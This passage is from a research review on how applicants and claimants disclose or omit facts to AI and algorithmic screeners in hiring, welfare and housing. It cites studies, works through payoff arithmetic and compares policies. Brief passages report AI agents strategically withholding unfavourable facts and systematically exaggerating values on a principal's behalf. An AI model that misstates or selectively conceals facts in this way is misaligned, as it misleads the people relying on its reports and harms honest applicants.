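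A game called The Chameleon shows a similar weakness. All the players except one, the chameleon, know a secret word, and each player gives a one-word clue. The others win if they identify the chameleon and it then fails to guess the word. In Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, GPT-5 players identified a GPT-5 chameleon in 64% of four-player games but won none of them, because their clues had revealed the word. They could have won 23% of games by ignoring the word.

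These rates may overstate what an ordinary screener would recover. Huang and colleagues chose facts that affect everyday behaviour and instructed the second model to look for secrets. A screener is instructed to assess job suitability and may never consider the applicant's health.

### Recovery does not prove use

A screener that can recover a trait may still not use it in scoring. Chen and Xiao found almost no difference in scores between the backgrounds that their models identified well. A model's own explanations cannot establish whether it used the trait. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives an example in which a model approved a loan application in flawless English and rejected one with the same financial details but frequent grammatical errors. Its explanations for both decisions mentioned only the applicant's finances and circumstances, not the quality of the English.

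A comparison of average scores can also mislead. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) uses 60,800 résumés built from US population statistics. It splits the indirect effect of a trait such as race into a part that runs through education and experience and a part that runs through name and address. If better qualifications raised one group's average by 2 points and clues in names and addresses lowered it by 2, the averages would show no difference even though the screener was penalizing the group.

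The woman's gap poses a similar problem, because 14 months out of work also means 14 months less experience. To test whether a suspected illness lowers her score, a researcher would have to keep the gap and her experience the same and vary only the clue to why she was out of work.

### How recovery reduces the gain from silence

Suppose the screener recovers the woman's illness with probability p and then gives her 64, as if she had stated it. Otherwise it gives her 71. Her expected score if she stays silent is

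71 × (1 − p) + 64 × p = 71 − 7p.

If she states the illness, she scores 64 for certain, so staying silent gains her 7(1 − p) points on average. If she stays silent and the cutoff is 68, she goes forward only if the screener fails to recover the illness, which happens with probability 1 − p.

| Chance of recovery | Expected score for silence | Average gain over stating the illness | Chance of going forward |
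|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.00 | 7.00 | 100% |
| 25% | 69.25 | 5.25 | 75% |
| 50% | 67.50 | 3.50 | 50% |
| 75% | 65.75 | 1.75 | 25% |
| 100% | 64.00 | 0.00 | 0% |

Once the screener has more than a 3/7 chance (about 43%) of inferring the illness she left out, the applicant's expected score is below the cutoff. Silence is still her better choice, because stating the illness would mean certain rejection. The screener's ability to infer omissions therefore reduces the benefit of silence, but removes it only if the screener never misses one.

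This changes if the screener penalizes her for concealment. Suppose it gives her 60 when it infers an illness she did not state. Her expected score for silence is then 71 − 11p, which falls below the 64 she would get for stating the illness once p exceeds 7/11, or about 64%. With a cutoff of 68, she would still do better to stay silent, because a score of 64 would get her rejected anyway. If the cutoff were 62, she would be certain to go forward by stating the illness but would risk rejection by omitting it.

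A screener can also guess wrong about what was left out. Chen and Xiao's models tended to name a background even when the clues were weak, instead of answering "cannot determine". If a screener guessed at illness as readily, healthy applicants with similar gaps would lose points too.

### Noticing that something is missing

A model can treat an omission as a warning sign only if it notices the omission. *AbsenceBench* (Fu et al., 2025) tested whether models could identify what had been removed from a document when they were also given the original. The models did poorly, and did worse when less had been removed. Placeholders marking the gaps helped substantially, which suggests that a screener would more easily notice an unanswered question on a form than the omission of a fact that nobody asked about.

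Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same weakness in models that check medical notes against a transcript of the consultation. They paired accurate notes with copies containing one error and measured how often a model scored the flawed copy lower. Guessing would give 50%. Across eight ways of setting up the task, the rate was 79% to 94% for additions and alterations, but only 50% to 63% for omissions. An earlier study they cite found that doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors.

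Rewording the instructions did not solve the problem. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. The more sensitive of two such methods still detected only 36.9% of the flawed notes, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the accurate ones.

An employer could likewise give its screener a checklist of expected information, including an explanation for every long gap. But a job application does not contain the missing fact, as the medical transcript does. The screener could use the checklist to find that the woman had not explained her gap, but not that she had been ill. The checklist would reveal nothing about the man's burglary conviction if the form had no question about convictions.

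### What models make of missing information

A model that knows a fact is missing still has to decide what its absence means. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Absence Is Evidence* with questions such as whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. The answer is "no" if the phrase is absent from a complete index of titles, but "unknown" if it is absent from the top 20 search results. They kept the question and the listed facts the same and varied only how much the source covered. One set of questions concerned eligibility for grants.

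Models from three families often answered "no" when the record was only partial, especially when they had to infer from the type of source that it was incomplete. Changing the prompt did not reliably fix this, and often made the models answer "unknown" even when a complete record justified a "no".

A CV is a partial record. A screener that treats it as complete would take a CV that mentions no conviction as proof of a clean record, which would benefit an applicant who kept quiet about one. The same mistake would hurt an applicant who forgot to list a qualification. Zhao and Wei's rule that missing evidence should be treated as unknown would prevent both errors.

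Marking information as missing may not be enough to change how a model interprets its absence. Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025), in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, asked models to use laboratory tests to predict deaths among 500 heart patients. Doctors order some tests only when they suspect a serious problem, so a missing test can be a good sign. The models did not use this on their own, even when the record said "Not measured", but they could when told to consider what the missing tests might mean.

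The result applies only partly to job applications, because doctors do not skip tests to hide anything. It still suggests that one sentence in an employer's instructions could change how a screener treats a blank.

### Models as readers in disclosure games

The experiment closest to screening is a game in *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026). The game has versions about recruitment, insurance claims and used cars. In the recruitment version, one model plays an applicant with 12 or 24 attributes, such as coding ability and teamwork, each rated from 0 to 4. The applicant chooses which to mention and may lie. Another model plays the recruiter, checks a few claims and estimates every attribute, including those the applicant omitted.

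The researchers measured the reader's pessimism about omitted attributes as

Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − θ̂ᵢ),

where μᵢ is the value the reader would expect before receiving any message, θ̂ᵢ is its estimate and wᵢ is the attribute's importance. A positive total means that the reader marked silence down. Across the three versions, the five models averaged between 0.03 and 0.10 in games with 12 attributes. In games with 24, Kimi K2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini averaged −0.01, 0.00 and −0.02. These totals also depend on how much the senders omitted, so they do not convert directly into a silence penalty.

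The readers were told to assume the expected value for an unmentioned attribute if they had no relevant information, which may explain why they were not more suspicious. Senders also paid a cost for each claim, so they could have left an attribute out to avoid the cost rather than to hide it. A screener without these instructions, reading applications that cost nothing to complete, might judge omissions more harshly.

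Mahmud and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash left out the most information when it was the sender, and that this made readers more pessimistic and hurt its results. But its messages scored about 1 out of 5 for persuasiveness, while the other models' scored between 3.7 and 4.0, so omission may not fully explain the worse results.

In another version, the reader automatically learned the truth about any attribute the sender disclosed. The sender, Grok 4.1 Fast, largely stopped inventing things and left out unfavourable attributes instead. A model that helps applicants write may also leave out unfavourable facts when it expects the employer to check claims.

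Even a model that draws the right inference from silence may not act on it. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied three open models in simple matrix games, a form of poker and The Chameleon. They trained simple statistical tools to read hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from a model's internal activity. These readings were usually more accurate than the model's answers to direct questions about the same facts. Choosing the best action based on these readings would have improved the payoff in about 95% of games.

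By analogy, a screener's internal activity might indicate that an unexplained gap probably means illness without this changing the score it gives. Asking the model about the gap would then be a poor way to predict the score. The analogy is limited because the games have explicit payoffs, which a screener lacks, and the models infer hidden facts mainly from what other players do. The three models also had between 20 and 70 billion parameters, far fewer than the current leading models.

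### A direct test

No published experiment appears to test how a model screener responds to all the ways an applicant can be silent. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* included a refusal to answer, but not a blank answer or a form without the question. A fuller test would have the model separately score five versions of the same application.

The table shows what three kinds of screener would do with the woman's application, assuming, as before, that 71 is the average score for people with such a gap.

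| Version | Silence as bad news | Silence as "no illness" | Silence as unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness denied | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Illness stated | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Answer refused | 64 | 75 | 71 |
| Answer left blank | 64 | 75 | 71 |
| Question never asked | 71 | 75 | 71 |

The first screener gives 71 when the form doesn't ask about health, because healthy applicants then have no prompt to say they are well. A real screener might also score a refusal below a blank, since a blank could be an oversight.

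Researchers would need to run all five versions twice, once with clues to the illness elsewhere in the application and once without. If the clues lower the score when the form never asks about the illness, the screener is inferring the illness from them and using it. If leaving the question blank scores lower than never being asked, even without clues, the screener is penalizing the missing answer itself.

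## How job applicants change what they reveal

Applicants rarely know how much disclosing a fact will hurt their chances or how a screener will treat an omission, so they act on what they believe. Experiments show that people present themselves differently when they expect AI to assess them, based on what they guess it rewards. Evidence that they also withhold damaging facts is more limited and comes mostly from interviews with disabled job-seekers.

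### The belief that AI values analysis

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. People who expected AI to assess them described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human assessor. The researchers call this the AI assessment effect.

The researchers first tested this on the freelancing site Upwork, with two openings for the same event-planning job. One advert said AI would assess the applications, and the other said a person would. Applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical), averaging 4.41 for the AI-assessed opening and 4.02 for the other. The researchers could not guarantee random assignment, and only about a fifth of the freelancers they invited applied, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

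Controlled experiments gave similar results. In one, 1,138 people described how they approach tasks. Their average analytical rating was 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected AI. Expecting AI therefore shifted people's self-descriptions more than twice as far as expecting a human did.

Participants repeated the ratings at least four days later, some with a different assessor. Goergen and colleagues then imagined an employer that accepts only people who rate themselves above 6. With that cutoff, 27% of participants would get the job only if AI assessed them. A small average shift can therefore change who gets the job, but some of these people might have crossed the cutoff even with the same assessor, because answers vary from day to day.

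In another experiment, 1,789 people trying to qualify for a research pool ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The researchers added up the ranks of the four analytical attributes, which gave a total between 10 (all at the top) and 26 (all at the bottom). The median was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to judge their ranking and 18 for those who expected a person.

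Three later experiments repeated the task and added a third group. The table shows the median totals. A lower total means a more analytical self-description.

| What the third group did or learned | Human assessor | AI assessor | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote why their expectations of the AI might be wrong | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Wrote why the AI might focus on emotion and intuition | 20 | 19 | 21 |
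| Learned that AI does the early assessment and a human makes the final decision | 20 | 18 | 19 |

The first exercise removed the effect and the second reversed it, although participants learned nothing in either about how the algorithm scored them. This is the strongest evidence that applicants adapt to their guess about the scoring rule and not to the real rule. The last row shows that keeping a human in charge of the decision weakened the effect but did not remove it, which matters for employers that do this.

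These results show that people shifted emphasis, but not that anyone withheld a fact. People had to rank all eight attributes, so they could not leave one out, and the researchers had chosen attributes that were about equally favourable. But in the experiment with repeated ratings, people who expected AI assessment also played down their creativity, risk-taking, effort, and ethical and social considerations. A nurse who shares the belief that AI gives little weight to ethics would have less reason to mention the dosing error she reported.

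### Embellishment in AI interviews

Psychologists use the term "impression management" for attempts to control how others see us. Applicants do this honestly when they draw attention to real strengths, and deceptively when they exaggerate their strengths or invent new ones. Interview researchers often count hiding unfavourable facts as deceptive too, so their measures can mix honest omission with lying.

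Suen and Hung studied honest and deceptive impression management in video interviews. In *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces* (2024), they tested three interfaces with real applicants, who recorded their answers without an interviewer present. The amount of each kind that applicants reported varied with the interface. *Comparing job applicant deception in asynchronous vs synchronous video interviews* (2025) covered 144 pairs of applicants and interviewers. Applicants deceived less in recorded interviews than in live ones, and AI-assisted assessment reduced the more extensive kind of invention in both formats.

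Lakhiwal, Liu, Suen and colleagues found the opposite effect of AI in *From Opacity to Transparency*. Across eight studies, interviewees felt more stress and embellished more when an algorithm would evaluate them than when a human would. According to the University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?*, participants defended embellishing as necessary in an unpredictable environment.

Differences in how well applicants understood the assessment may explain the conflict. Lakhiwal and colleagues told one group that the system would analyze facial expressions, the sentiment of their words and specific keywords, and would rate teamwork, job-related abilities, work style and personality. This group embellished no more than people facing a human evaluator.

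Knowing more about the rule made applicants in this study more honest, whereas in the standard model of strategic classification, people use such knowledge to game the rule. The explanation listed what the system measured but not how much each factor counted, so it may have calmed applicants without giving them much to exploit. A more detailed explanation could have a different effect.

In these experiments, the AI scored interviewees who stretched the truth as highly as those who really had the same qualifications, which puts honest applicants at a disadvantage. Human evaluators tended to penalize embellishment, but when they could see the AI's scores, they relied on them and discounted their own judgment. Suen and Hung's interviewers were worse at detecting deception and generally noticed only extensive faking in recorded interviews.

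### What disabled applicants withhold

*Breaking Barriers* (Knowable Me, 2025), commissioned by the charity Guide Dogs NSW/ACT, provides more direct evidence of omission by disabled people in Australia. It draws on a survey of 300 people and interviews with job-seekers and recruiters. Most participants avoided disclosing a disability early in an application because they feared discrimination or automatic disqualification, especially by automated systems.

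Some applicants said they adapt their applications to the reader. One participant puts more into an application when a person will read it, and keeps it short for a bot. Another wanted a human reader because they thought a computer couldn't tell time off for illness from a lack of motivation. An applicant who reasons this way might explain a 14-month gap to a recruiter but give a model only the dates.

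Many participants asked for an adjustment without naming a condition, for example by saying they would need an interpreter. The deaf programmer could request captions the same way, though a reader would probably guess why. Applicants found it harder to stay silent when employers asked directly. One blind or low-vision participant wanted employers to judge her on her abilities first, but said, "sometimes they ask and I feel like I can't lie."

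Some applicants disclosed early to qualify for schemes that guarantee an interview, and others did so to find out whether an employer was prejudiced before they put in more time.

AI interviews can remove that second reason for candour. For *Surveilling Suitability*, Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues (2026) spoke to 19 disabled people in the United States, nine of whom had done an AI interview. A few had mentioned their disability to human interviewers to see how the interviewers reacted, which is impossible when an applicant records answers alone. Several also worried that software that tries to detect disability would take away their choice about when to disclose it.

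During the sessions, the researchers gradually showed participants how such systems turn faces and voices into scores. Several said that learning this would make them more guarded about what they disclosed. They considered withholding jobs or education that might suggest a disability, although they recognized that this would hurt their chances. Lakhiwal and colleagues' explanation was mostly about job-related qualities, while these participants learned about measurements that they thought would count against them.

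Applicants may also misunderstand what kind of system is screening them. The blind and low-vision job-seekers in *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) believed that AI follows fixed rules and keywords and lacks a human reader's flexibility. That describes an old keyword filter better than a language model, which might penalize or excuse an illness that a filter would ignore. But Knowable Me found that much of what recruiters call AI is still rule-based filtering, so the belief is sometimes correct.

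These accounts come from people who volunteered to discuss their experiences, and many of them distrusted human employers too. The accounts make it plausible that automation leads people to disclose less, but they don't establish how much less. An experiment could measure this by randomly telling applicants that either a person or a model would read their answers, then counting how many explained their career gaps in response to an optional question. No published study appears to have done this for disability, age or career gaps.

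### Applicants who drop out

Some people respond by not applying or by abandoning an application they have started. They then reveal nothing further, and the employer cannot learn why.

*AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a field experiment with 4,562 job-seekers. Participation was about a quarter lower among those told that AI would match them with employers than among those told that humans would, or those told nothing about who would. Employers therefore also face a penalty for disclosure, because those that disclose their use of AI lose applicants they would have kept by saying nothing.

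In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants for technology jobs to a recorded interview, a live online interview or no interview. Compared with no interview, a live one reduced the share who continued by 17 percentage points and a recorded one by 45 points, or about 53%. Many of the best-qualified applicants dropped out. In a separate experiment with more than 600 people, participants were reluctant because they believed that recorded interviews were less fair and that more candidates would be competing. The drop reflects the recorded format more than AI, because human recruiters were to assess some of the recorded interviews.

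Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. Yet the AI tool in the study gave women higher scores than human evaluators did, and the shortlists based on its scores included more women. Some of the women who dropped out might therefore have done better with the AI than with a recruiter. If they left because they expected the AI to treat them unfairly, they were mistaken.

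### Choosing an interviewer

An employer can also let applicants choose between a human and an AI interviewer, but the choice itself may reveal something about the applicant. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes research by Jabarian and Reshidi (2026) on 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs. They randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice between the two. They used the choices, hiring decisions and later retention to model how applicants and employers behave.

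In the model, applicants pick the interviewer who they think will make them look stronger. The table shows who gains and who loses compared with when nobody chooses.

| How the employer treats the choice | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Applicants | The employer |
| Uses it without applicants knowing | The employer and high-ability applicants | Low-ability applicants |
| Uses it, and applicants know | The employer and high-ability applicants, slightly | Low-ability applicants |

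An employer that ignores its applicants' choice of setting loses, because applicants have picked the one that makes them look best. It hires more people, including more who are poorly suited to the job.

The choice can carry information. Suppose 70 of 100 strong applicants and 90 of 100 weak ones choose the AI.

| Choice | Strong | Weak | Share who are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI interviewer | 70 | 90 | 44% |
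| Human interviewer | 30 | 10 | 75% |

Before the choice, the employer would put each applicant's chance of being strong at 50%. Choosing the AI lowers that estimate by 6 points. Choosing a human is less common and reveals more, raising the estimate by 25 points. Once weak applicants realize this, some will choose the human interviewer to look stronger, which will weaken the signal. That may be why the gains are only slight when everyone understands the choice.

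The example assumes that strong applicants are more likely to choose a human, but in a real job market they could be less likely to. The overall share choosing AI is realistic. In an experiment with customer-service applicants in the Philippines, nearly 80% of those offered a choice picked the AI, according to Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*.

An applicant can leave an illness off a form, but she cannot hide which interviewer she chose. That choice may have nothing to do with ability. The deaf programmer might choose the interviewer that offers reliable captions, and an employer that treats her choice as a sign of weakness would penalize her for needing captions. The employer could prevent this by assigning interviewers at random and providing captions with both, or by hiding the choice from whoever makes the hiring decision.

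### Applicants who act through a language model

Applicants increasingly let a language model decide what to emphasize. In simulations by Xie and colleagues, models advised applicants on where to put their effort, but not on what to leave out. In the hiring simulation, an applicant could work on her education and computer skills, which made her better qualified, or on her previous salary and self-reported years of coding, which only made her look better. Across the simulations, the models' advice generally improved applicants' real qualifications as well as their scores, and it spread effort more evenly across features than the standard theory predicts.

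*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) studied an AI writing tool on an online job platform and found that workers submitted most of the cover letters it wrote with little or no change. So if a draft mentions an illness or leaves out a useful fact, many applicants may send it without having decided what to reveal.

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, tested how much models reveal when they have a reason to hold back. They used a classic model of cheap talk, which is communication that costs nothing and that the receiver cannot check. The sender knows a true value ω between 0 and 1 and sends a message. The receiver then chooses an estimate a. Their payoffs are

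receiver: −(a − ω)²

sender: −(a − ω − b)².

The receiver wants the estimate to equal ω, while the sender wants it to be higher by b. The sender has the same interest as an applicant who wants to seem somewhat better than she is.

Suppose the sender wants the receiver's estimate to be higher than her true value by b. If the receiver took exact numbers at face value, she would always inflate them. In theory, only ranges are credible, and each must be longer than the one below it by 4b. When b is 0.12, there can be at most two ranges. Their lengths, ℓ and ℓ + 0.48, must add up to 1, so the ranges are 0 to 0.26 and 0.26 to 1. The receiver responds with the midpoint, either 0.13 or 0.63. A sender whose true value is exactly 0.26 would like an estimate of 0.38, which is equally far from both midpoints, so she has no reason to misstate her range.

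The researchers collected 39,569 messages from eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the theory's most informative equilibrium. These averages exclude Llama 3.3, which broke the required format too often. The models typically reported the true value plus b instead of a range, such as 0.62 when the true value was 0.50 and b was 0.12. A receiver who has learned the pattern subtracts 0.12 and recovers the truth, so the exaggeration gains the sender nothing. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference.

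An agent that behaves this way would serve an honest but discreet applicant badly, because it would say something false on her behalf and still reveal nearly everything. It could also hurt other applicants. If a screener learned to subtract 12 points from every application to correct for exaggeration, it would undervalue anyone who had written her own application without exaggerating.

The experiment does not show that models would be this open in a real application. The newer models could often state the correct ranges when told how many there should be, so they were capable of being vague. But vagueness would not have helped them, because the receiver had learned to interpret their messages. In the game by Mahmud and colleagues, however, Grok 4.1 Fast withheld unfavourable facts when the reader could check everything it disclosed.

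An applicant who uses an agent would be wise to tell it which facts to keep private and to read what it sends, though neither step is fully reliable. An agent that knows about the applicant's illness may still hint at it, as the assistants Huang and colleagues tested did with users' secrets.

If many applicants use the same agent, its default settings could also change what employers can infer from an omission. If the agent includes every relevant fact it has unless a client objects, an employer that recognizes the agent's applications could infer that a client with an unexplained employment gap probably told it to omit the reason. But if the agent never mentions any client's health, the missing explanation would reveal nothing about this client's health.

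## Disclosure and omission in welfare and housing

Employers look for the strongest applicants, while welfare agencies and housing services are supposed to find the people in greatest need. The woman with the 14-month gap loses seven points when she tells an employer about her illness, but the same illness could move her up the list for supported housing. In that case, her disclosure penalty would be negative, because she would rank lower if she left the illness out.

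Other facts work against a claimant. Savings above a limit can end a claim, a partner's income can count as the claimant's own, and a few hours of paid work can reduce that week's payment. Claimants often have facts of both kinds. A mother who sleeps in a car with her children may need to say so to get housing, but fear that disclosure will prompt a child-protection inquiry.

Claimants can withhold less information than job applicants. Job applicants often have a legal right not to mention a disability, but an agency cannot calculate an income-based payment without knowing the claimant's income. Benefit forms ask directly about money and household members, so a claimant who wants to hide either usually has to openly refuse to answer, lie or not apply.

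### Two applications in Rotterdam

*Turning noise into signal* (Kuseyri, 2026) describes two migrants in Rotterdam who changed their applications to fit an online form. Kuseyri, who had worked as a legal adviser at a local welfare foundation, visited libraries and neighbourhood centres where advisers help people apply.

Indra wanted a local tax waiver for people on low incomes. The form asked about her household, basic expenses, income and assets. She was eligible, but her rent was due a week later, so her bank balance looked higher than usual. She worried that the municipality would misread it, so she held back the finished application until the following week, after she had paid the rent.

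Amir had emergency surgery and lost his job soon after. His family was technically eligible for a range of benefits, but he had to give his wife's citizen service number so that the authorities could assess them as a couple. She had no number because she was still waiting for an immigration decision that seemed months away. The authorities advised Amir to apply as a single parent and add her details later. Kuseyri notes that leaving her out might amount to fraud, and that the advice made the couple extremely anxious.

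Kuseyri thinks both people were trying to describe their real lives in a form that a rigid system could process, and rejects the idea that either was manipulating it. But the risks in the two cases are very different. The table compares both cases with that of an invented claimant who does conceal something.

| Claimant | What the application shows | What is true | Type of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
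| Indra | Her balance after paying rent | The money has gone to her landlord | Legitimate timing |
| Amir | No wife | He has a wife, and the authorities told him to leave her out | Forced omission |
| Invented claimant | His balance after moving savings to a friend's account | He can have the money back whenever he wants | Concealment |

The balance Indra reported was accurate on the day she applied. Her delay arguably gave the municipality a better picture of her finances, since the earlier balance included money she already owed.

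Amir's case is harder because, if the form asked whether he had a partner, applying as a single parent meant giving a false answer, not just leaving something out. The officials who advised him knew about his wife, but another official, or a program that compares records, might later see only that she was missing from the application. His safety would then depend on proving what the first officials told him. A box for "number not yet issued" would have let him tell the truth from the start.

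### When an omission is fraud

According to Gilman's *Code and Consequences* (2026), welfare fraud in the United States generally means intentionally misrepresenting or omitting information to get benefits one is not eligible for. A claimant can therefore commit fraud by omission alone, but only if the omission is intentional and she is not eligible for the benefits she receives.

By this definition, Indra did nothing wrong, because she was eligible and her application was accurate. A claimant who forgets to report a day's work lacks the intention the definition requires. Amir left his wife out deliberately, so his case would depend on whether he was eligible and whether the official advice shows that he was not trying to get more than he was due. If couples and single parents in his position receive the same amount, he gained nothing by the omission. A Dutch authority would apply Dutch law,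 which may use a different definition.

Agencies that search their records for fraud can detect a discrepancy more easily than an intent to deceive. In 2013, Michigan introduced an automated system called MiDAS to find fraud in unemployment claims. Over two years, it accused more than 40,000 people without any human involvement and demanded repayment plus penalties of 400% of the overpayment. Gilman reports that an audit found 93% of the accusations to be wrong. MiDAS did not distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes, and its notices led people to admit fraud inadvertently.

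Official fraud figures are also a poor guide to how often ordinary claimants deliberately leave things out. Gilman writes that most supposed welfare fraud before the pandemic was honest mistakes or theft by others, such as agency caseworkers. During the pandemic, thieves took an estimated $100 billion to $135 billion in unemployment benefits, and Gilman attributes most of the recent fraud to organized criminals.

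### Prompts to report earnings

Field experiments give better evidence of what people hide. The three described here took place in the United States, Indonesia and Kenya, and none used language models.

In August and September 2016, a US state worked with researchers to test whether messages on its benefits website would lead unemployed people to report casual earnings. Claimants had to state each week whether they had worked, and the state deducted any earnings from that week's payment. The experiment covered 9,833 claimants and 22,457 weekly submissions.

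The researchers randomly assigned claimants to see either no message or a pop-up after reporting no earnings. Some pop-ups said that nearly everyone in the claimant's county reported earnings accurately, or that misreporting could affect other unemployed people. Others mentioned checks or penalties, and some only reminded claimants to report earnings they had not yet been paid.

Across all claimants, the messages raised the share of submissions that reported work by about half a percentage point, from roughly 4.4%, an increase that could easily have been due to chance. Among claimants whom a machine-learning program placed in the top fifth of its 100-point scale for risk of misreporting, the share was 3.5% without a message and 7.1% with one. The messages had no clear effect on other claimants.

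In that high-risk group, every type of message except the plain reminder had a statistically significant effect. Forgetting may therefore not have been the main problem, but the estimate for the reminder was too imprecise to rule that explanation out. The high-risk claimants saw messages 5,440 times and reported about $23,000 in earnings that the state would otherwise have missed, or roughly $4 per message.

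Nobody audited the individual answers, so the experiment cannot show which claimants had lied. Because the groups were random, the higher reporting rate is still good evidence that some people had earnings they would otherwise have denied. They were not honest applicants in this sense, since they had first answered "no" to a yes-or-no question on the form. The experiment shows that a well-timed prompt can change a false answer, but not whether it would draw out a fact the form never asked about.

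### Hiding a television

A means test limits benefits to people whose income or wealth is below a set level. In countries where most households pay no income tax, governments often estimate income from possessions and housing. In *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) studied whether questions about possessions and housing change what people own or only what they report.

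Indonesia's government sends interviewers to about 25 million households every few years to decide who qualifies for help. For the 2015 round, Banerjee and colleagues randomly varied the questionnaire across the country's 34 provinces. Interviewers asked households in some provinces whether they owned a flat-screen television, and households in the others how many rooms they had. They also asked about either SIM cards or toilets, again chosen at random.

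Officials held local meetings to explain that the answers would help decide who received benefits. They kept the formula secret, as governments usually do, and left the added questions out of it. Households therefore had reason to believe that owning a television could count against them, although it did not.

About six months later, a separate national survey asked households what they owned. In the provinces where the government had asked about televisions, households were 15% less likely to report owning one. Sales figures from shops showed no matching fall. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that at least 96% of the decline was in reporting rather than ownership. The difference had disappeared a year later, and the other three questions had no detectable effect.

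The survey had no role in deciding benefits, but these households hid their televisions from its interviewers because one question had made a television seem risky to mention. This distorted the data that the government uses to calculate poverty rates. Job applicants who present themselves as more analytical to an AI assessor are likewise responding to what they think it rewards.

### Rules that allow for changed behaviour

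An institution can also plan for such reactions when it writes its rule. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tested this in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. Their app recorded people's phone use, like apps that base loan decisions on such data, but it paid people according to how closely their use matched that of, for example, a high earner.

The standard method gives each behaviour the weight that best predicts income among people with no reason to change. But once the rule pays people β for each extra call, they have a reason to make more. Suppose that making d extra calls costs a person cd²/2 in trouble and expense. Her net gain is βd − cd²/2, which is largest when

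d = β / c.

Björkegren and colleagues therefore choose weights that predict income, y, from behaviour after this change. With one behaviour, whose normal level is x, they minimize the average of

[y − β₀ − β(x + β/c)]².

To estimate c, they first paid people to change one behaviour at a time, and found that outgoing calls were much harder to change than outgoing texts. The standard rule for income deducted 0.395 cents for every text sent, and c for texts was 0.035, so the model predicts that a person would send 0.395 / 0.035 ≈ 11 fewer texts a week. The new rule kept most of the weight on outgoing calls and deducted only 0.107 cents per text, which reduces the predicted change to about three texts a week.

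The researchers then randomly varied which rule people faced and whether they could see it. The table shows the typical error in the payments, averaged over rules that predicted income, intelligence and phone activity.

| What participants knew | Standard rule | Rule that allows for changes |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the app was trying to predict | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| The full rule | $4.93 | $4.31 |

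Revealing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. When fully revealed, the new rule had an error only 8% higher than the standard rule had when kept secret. An agency using the new rule could therefore tell claimants how it decides and lose less accuracy than it might expect. But the errors under both rules were large relative to the payments, which averaged only about $3, and phone use explained only about 2% of the differences in income. These figures come from the 2020 version of the study, which the economists have since retitled *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

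The participants changed their behavior, and none of them could leave out a phone call. If the method were applied to omission, c would be close to zero because leaving out a fact takes almost no effort, and the rule would give that fact almost no weight. That might be acceptable for a television, which is only a rough sign of wealth, but not for a partner's income if the law makes the payment depend on it. The agency would have to ask about the income and check the answer against another source.

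### Scoring vulnerability by questionnaire

Housing services for homeless people usually have far more applicants than homes. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 75,000 people were homeless in Los Angeles in January 2024. The city's system had 22,266 permanent housing units, most of them occupied.

To decide who should get housing first, Los Angeles and more than a thousand other North American communities adopted a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool). The version for single adults has about 35 questions and scores vulnerability from 0 to 17. In Los Angeles, people who scored 8 or more used to be placed in line for permanent housing with support services, with the highest scorers first.

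The score depends on what people say about themselves, and many of the questions are about things people have good reason to hide. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the questions, which cover self-harm, jail, mental illness, selling prescribed painkillers, exchanging sex for money and sharing needles. The version for families includes a question about whether any child has recently experienced abuse or trauma.

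In a simplified example, each admission adds one point and a man's full history would score 9. If he leaves out his drug use and a night in jail, he scores 7 and misses the cutoff of 8. The answers that would get him housed are also ones he might not want the police or a future landlord to know. An applicant who trusts the interviewer, or who has heard how the scoring works, has an advantage over someone equally vulnerable who says less.

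Los Angeles found that White clients tended to score higher than others and that the score did not measure vulnerability accurately. The tool's creators had repeatedly said they never intended it for matching people to housing. Los Angeles has since revised the questionnaire and now uses the score to help decide eligibility, not to rank people. Johnston and colleagues do not say how much of the racial gap came from differences in what people were willing to reveal.

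Replacing a strict ranking with an eligibility threshold also changes the incentive to disclose. In a ranking, each additional hardship a person discloses can move them up. Under a threshold, one more disclosure matters only to people just below it, who still have as much reason as before to mention everything, and perhaps to exaggerate.

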